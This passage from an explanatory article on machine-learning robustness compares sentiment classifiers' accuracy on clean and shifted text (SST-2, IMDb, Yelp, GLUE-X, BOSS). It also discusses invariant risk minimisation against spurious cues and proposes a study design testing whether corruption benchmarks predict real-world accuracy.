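The advice about variety is still worth applying to text. If training on bad autocorrections also protects a classifier against bad autocompletions, IMDb-C may cover only two categories, misspellings (one operator) and wrong words (three operators). A researcher could check this by training a separate classifier on each operator and computing the overlap scores.

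### Evidence from sentiment datasets

For text, several studies have compared clean accuracy with accuracy on reviews from elsewhere. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained ten models on SST-2, whose sentences come from professional critics, and tested them on IMDb's longer reviews by ordinary viewers, then did the reverse. The table gives the percentage accuracies of seven of the models. Word2vec and GloVe are ready-made collections of word vectors.

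| Model | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 | Trained on SST-2: IMDb | Trained on IMDb: IMDb | Trained on IMDb: SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
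| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

Across all ten models, the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on the other dataset is 0.96 for models trained on SST-2 and 0.61 for models trained on IMDb. Much of the difference comes from one model, the LSTM with word2vec, which lost 26 points when trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2. Without it, the correlation for IMDb-trained models rises to 0.84. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the drop may have been due to one unlucky run.

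Models with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ a lot on new text. BERT Base was only half a point more accurate than the LSTM with GloVe on IMDb but almost eight points more accurate on SST-2. BERT was pretrained on a large amount of general text, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of that text partly explains the difference.

Making BERT larger had a less consistent effect. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared models at equal clean accuracy by training each on subsets of different sizes and interpolating between the results. When they trained on IMDb, larger BERT models had higher effective robustness, averaged over other sentiment datasets. When they trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, larger models had lower effective robustness, because they improved on SST-2 but not on IMDb. Liu and colleagues attribute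 this to the difference in length, since the models were trained only on single sentences and tested on whole paragraphs.

Hendrycks and colleagues' results fit this pattern. BERT Large scored 1.7 points higher than BERT Base on SST-2. Based on the line through all ten models, it should have gained 1.9 points on IMDb, but it gained only 0.8. Testing on IMDb-C could not reveal this kind of weakness, because its corrupted reviews are about as long as the originals.

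Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested more models on more datasets in *GLUE-X*. They trained 19 language models on eight tasks and tested them on 13 datasets from other sources. For sentiment, the training data was SST-2 and the new sources were IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian online shop. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 94.7% on these four, and the worst, GPT-2, averaged 82.5%. People who had read only a few SST-2 examples scored 92.4%, lower than seven of the models did.

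Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy on most tasks. The relation was inverse on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, possibly because the test set is small. The published clean and shifted scores, averaged over the eight tasks, have a correlation of 0.96. Models still differ in effective robustness, which is how far a model's shifted score exceeds the score predicted from its clean one. T5-small ranked twelfth of 19 on shifted data but had the highest effective robustness, at 2.6 points.

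### When the other dataset is too easy

A small drop in accuracy on a new dataset may mean only that the dataset is easy. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected the pairs of training and test data used in 177 papers on robustness. They trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, most of them three times each, and tested them on 101 such pairs. For 14 of the pairs that use ordinary text from another source, at least one model had over 90% clean accuracy and lost no more than three points. They conclude that further research on these pairs is unlikely to reveal much about robustness.

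Many of the sentiment pairs are among them. The largest T5 model, trained on SST-2, gave these results:

| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.99% |
| Yelp | 97.45% |
| Amazon | 95.73% |
| IMDb | 95.30% |

The model did better on Yelp than on the kind of text it was trained on, so Yelp reviews must be easier to classify. This is another reason to use a fitted line instead of the raw drop in accuracy. If every ordinary model gains a point on Yelp, a model whose accuracy doesn't change has negative effective robustness there. For each pair, Gupta and colleagues also report the model that lost the least accuracy (or gained the most), so these results are the best of 19 models.

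On other tasks, high clean accuracy was a much less reliable predictor of accuracy on new data. In paraphrase detection, a model with about 93% clean accuracy got only 51% on sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. But people wrote or selected those pairs to be difficult, so they aren't typical of text from another source.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, also found that earlier studies had used shifts that were too easy. They built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets across five tasks, choosing datasets that differ clearly from one another and pose a challenging shift. They found three typical relations between clean and shifted accuracy on BOSS, so a line that fits one pair of datasets may not fit another.

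They also found that the ranking can reverse between types of model. With enough training data, smaller models trained for the task did significantly better than large language models on clean data, but large language models with a few examples in the prompt did better on shifted data. A line relating clean accuracy to shifted accuracy, if fitted only to the trained models, would therefore underestimate the prompted models' accuracy on shifted data.

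Effective robustness is harder to interpret for a prompted model because its training data is a huge mixture of text that may include film reviews, product reviews and tweets. IMDb is therefore no more its training distribution than Amazon is. A tester can still compute how far the model's accuracy lies above a line fitted to IMDb classifiers, but the result may reflect the breadth of its training data more than any ability to handle unfamiliar text.

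### Misleading cues

A classifier can also learn a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. For example, if most reviews of one actor's films are negative, the classifier may treat the actor's name as a sign of a negative review. Using this cue raises accuracy on text where the pattern holds but lowers it where the pattern reverses.

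Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created such cues on purpose to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method meant to ignore them. IRM needs training data in at least two groups, called environments, in which the cue is reliable to different degrees. It minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1,

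where Φ is the classifier's output, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient shows whether multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment.

Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. If equal amounts of data from both are pooled, the cue is right 80% of the time, and a classifier trained on that data gives it a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The best weight would be 0.85 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, so the classifier is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. Both errors add to the penalty. A word like "dreadful", which is equally reliable in both environments, adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the classifier does better when it relies on that word instead.

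Grunenwald and colleagues tried three kinds of cue on three datasets. Their IMDB dataset consists of plot descriptions to be classified as thrillers or romances, not reviews labelled by sentiment. One cue was a neutral word, "pine" or "ash", inserted before common words such as "the"; another was the length of the description; and the third depended on a hidden factor that also influenced the label. The table shows percent accuracy on these descriptions.

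| Cue | Standard, cue as in training | Standard, cue reversed | IRM, cue as in training | IRM, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 81.2 | 14.7 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| Length | 79.4 | 20.9 | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| Hidden factor | 74.0 | 62.2 | 71.8 | 69.1 |

Across the nine combinations of cue and dataset, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data and gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the cue was reversed. The standard classifier's accuracy of 14.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so it was relying on the inserted word and ignoring most of the plot.

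Random typos would hardly reveal this fault. At severity 0.2, IMDb-C's program would leave about 24 of 30 inserted copies of "pine" intact, and it would almost never change one into "ash". The remaining copies would still indicate the right label, so the classifier would probably keep most of its accuracy. It might look more robust than the IRM version, which depends on words that appear only once or twice and can be destroyed by a typo. To find the fault, a tester has to reverse the cue or collect text in which it no longer predicts the label.

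These cues are stronger than most real ones, and a complete reversal is rare. Grunenwald and colleagues ran a more realistic test by inserting actors' names into real IMDb reviews. In the training data, Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones.

| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM with a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
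| Unmodified | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Misleading names lower IRM's accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 18.5 for standard training, but IRM is also less accurate on unmodified reviews (71.6% compared with 75.9%). IRM would be the better choice only if more than 31% of incoming reviews had a misleading name and the rest were unmodified. A weaker penalty protected less against misleading names, but its accuracy over all the test conditions was 74.5%, about the same as the 73.9% for standard training.

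All these classifiers used a fixed DistilBERT model and trained only a single layer on top of it, which explains the low 76% accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews. Models with all layers trained might depend less on the names, or they might still use them while keeping the penalty low.

### A direct test for text

None of these text studies compares corrupted accuracy with accuracy under natural shift across many models. Zhang and colleagues measured both, but only for one type of transformer, and one model can't show a correlation. Taori and colleagues' design would work for text with a few changes:

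1. Train a wide range of classifiers on the IMDb training reviews, from bags of words to current language models. Include some with defences, such as noise training or a spelling corrector.
2. Test each one on clean IMDb reviews, on each IMDb-C operator separately at severities of 0.1 and 0.3, and on several natural sources such as product reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets. People should check a sample of the labels in every set.
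3. Use the classifiers without defences to fit one line from clean to corrupted accuracy and another from clean accuracy to each natural source.
4. Compute both kinds of effective robustness for the remaining classifiers and correlate them.

If a classifier's clean accuracy is half a point too high by chance, both lines predict accuracies that are too high, and both of its effective robustness scores come out too low. Across many classifiers, such errors would make the two scores correlate even if they were unrelated. Measuring clean accuracy on a different half of the clean reviews for each line removes this problem. The corrupted reviews should then be made from the half used to predict corrupted accuracy, so that the two scores have no films in common.

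When testing whether corrupted accuracy predicts accuracy on real text, the number of classifiers matters more than the number of corrupted reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 29 independent classifiers. For a correlation of 0.24, like the one for images, it needs about 134. Five training runs of the same BERT model count as fewer than five classifiers because they aren't independent.

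The natural test sets have to be large as well. Suppose the classifiers' true effective robustness on product reviews has a standard deviation of one point. With 1,000 reviews and an accuracy of 90%, sampling error is about as large, and a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as roughly 0.36. With 25,000 reviews, it would be measured as 0.49.

A prediction test would be more useful to the kettle company than a correlation. For each classifier, the researcher would fit a formula to the other classifiers and use it to predict that classifier's accuracy on product reviews, first from clean accuracy alone and then from clean and corrupted accuracy together. If adding corrupted accuracy cut the typical error from 3 points to 2, a corruption benchmark would be worth running before buying. If the error stayed at 3, the company would learn more by labelling a few hundred of its own reviews.
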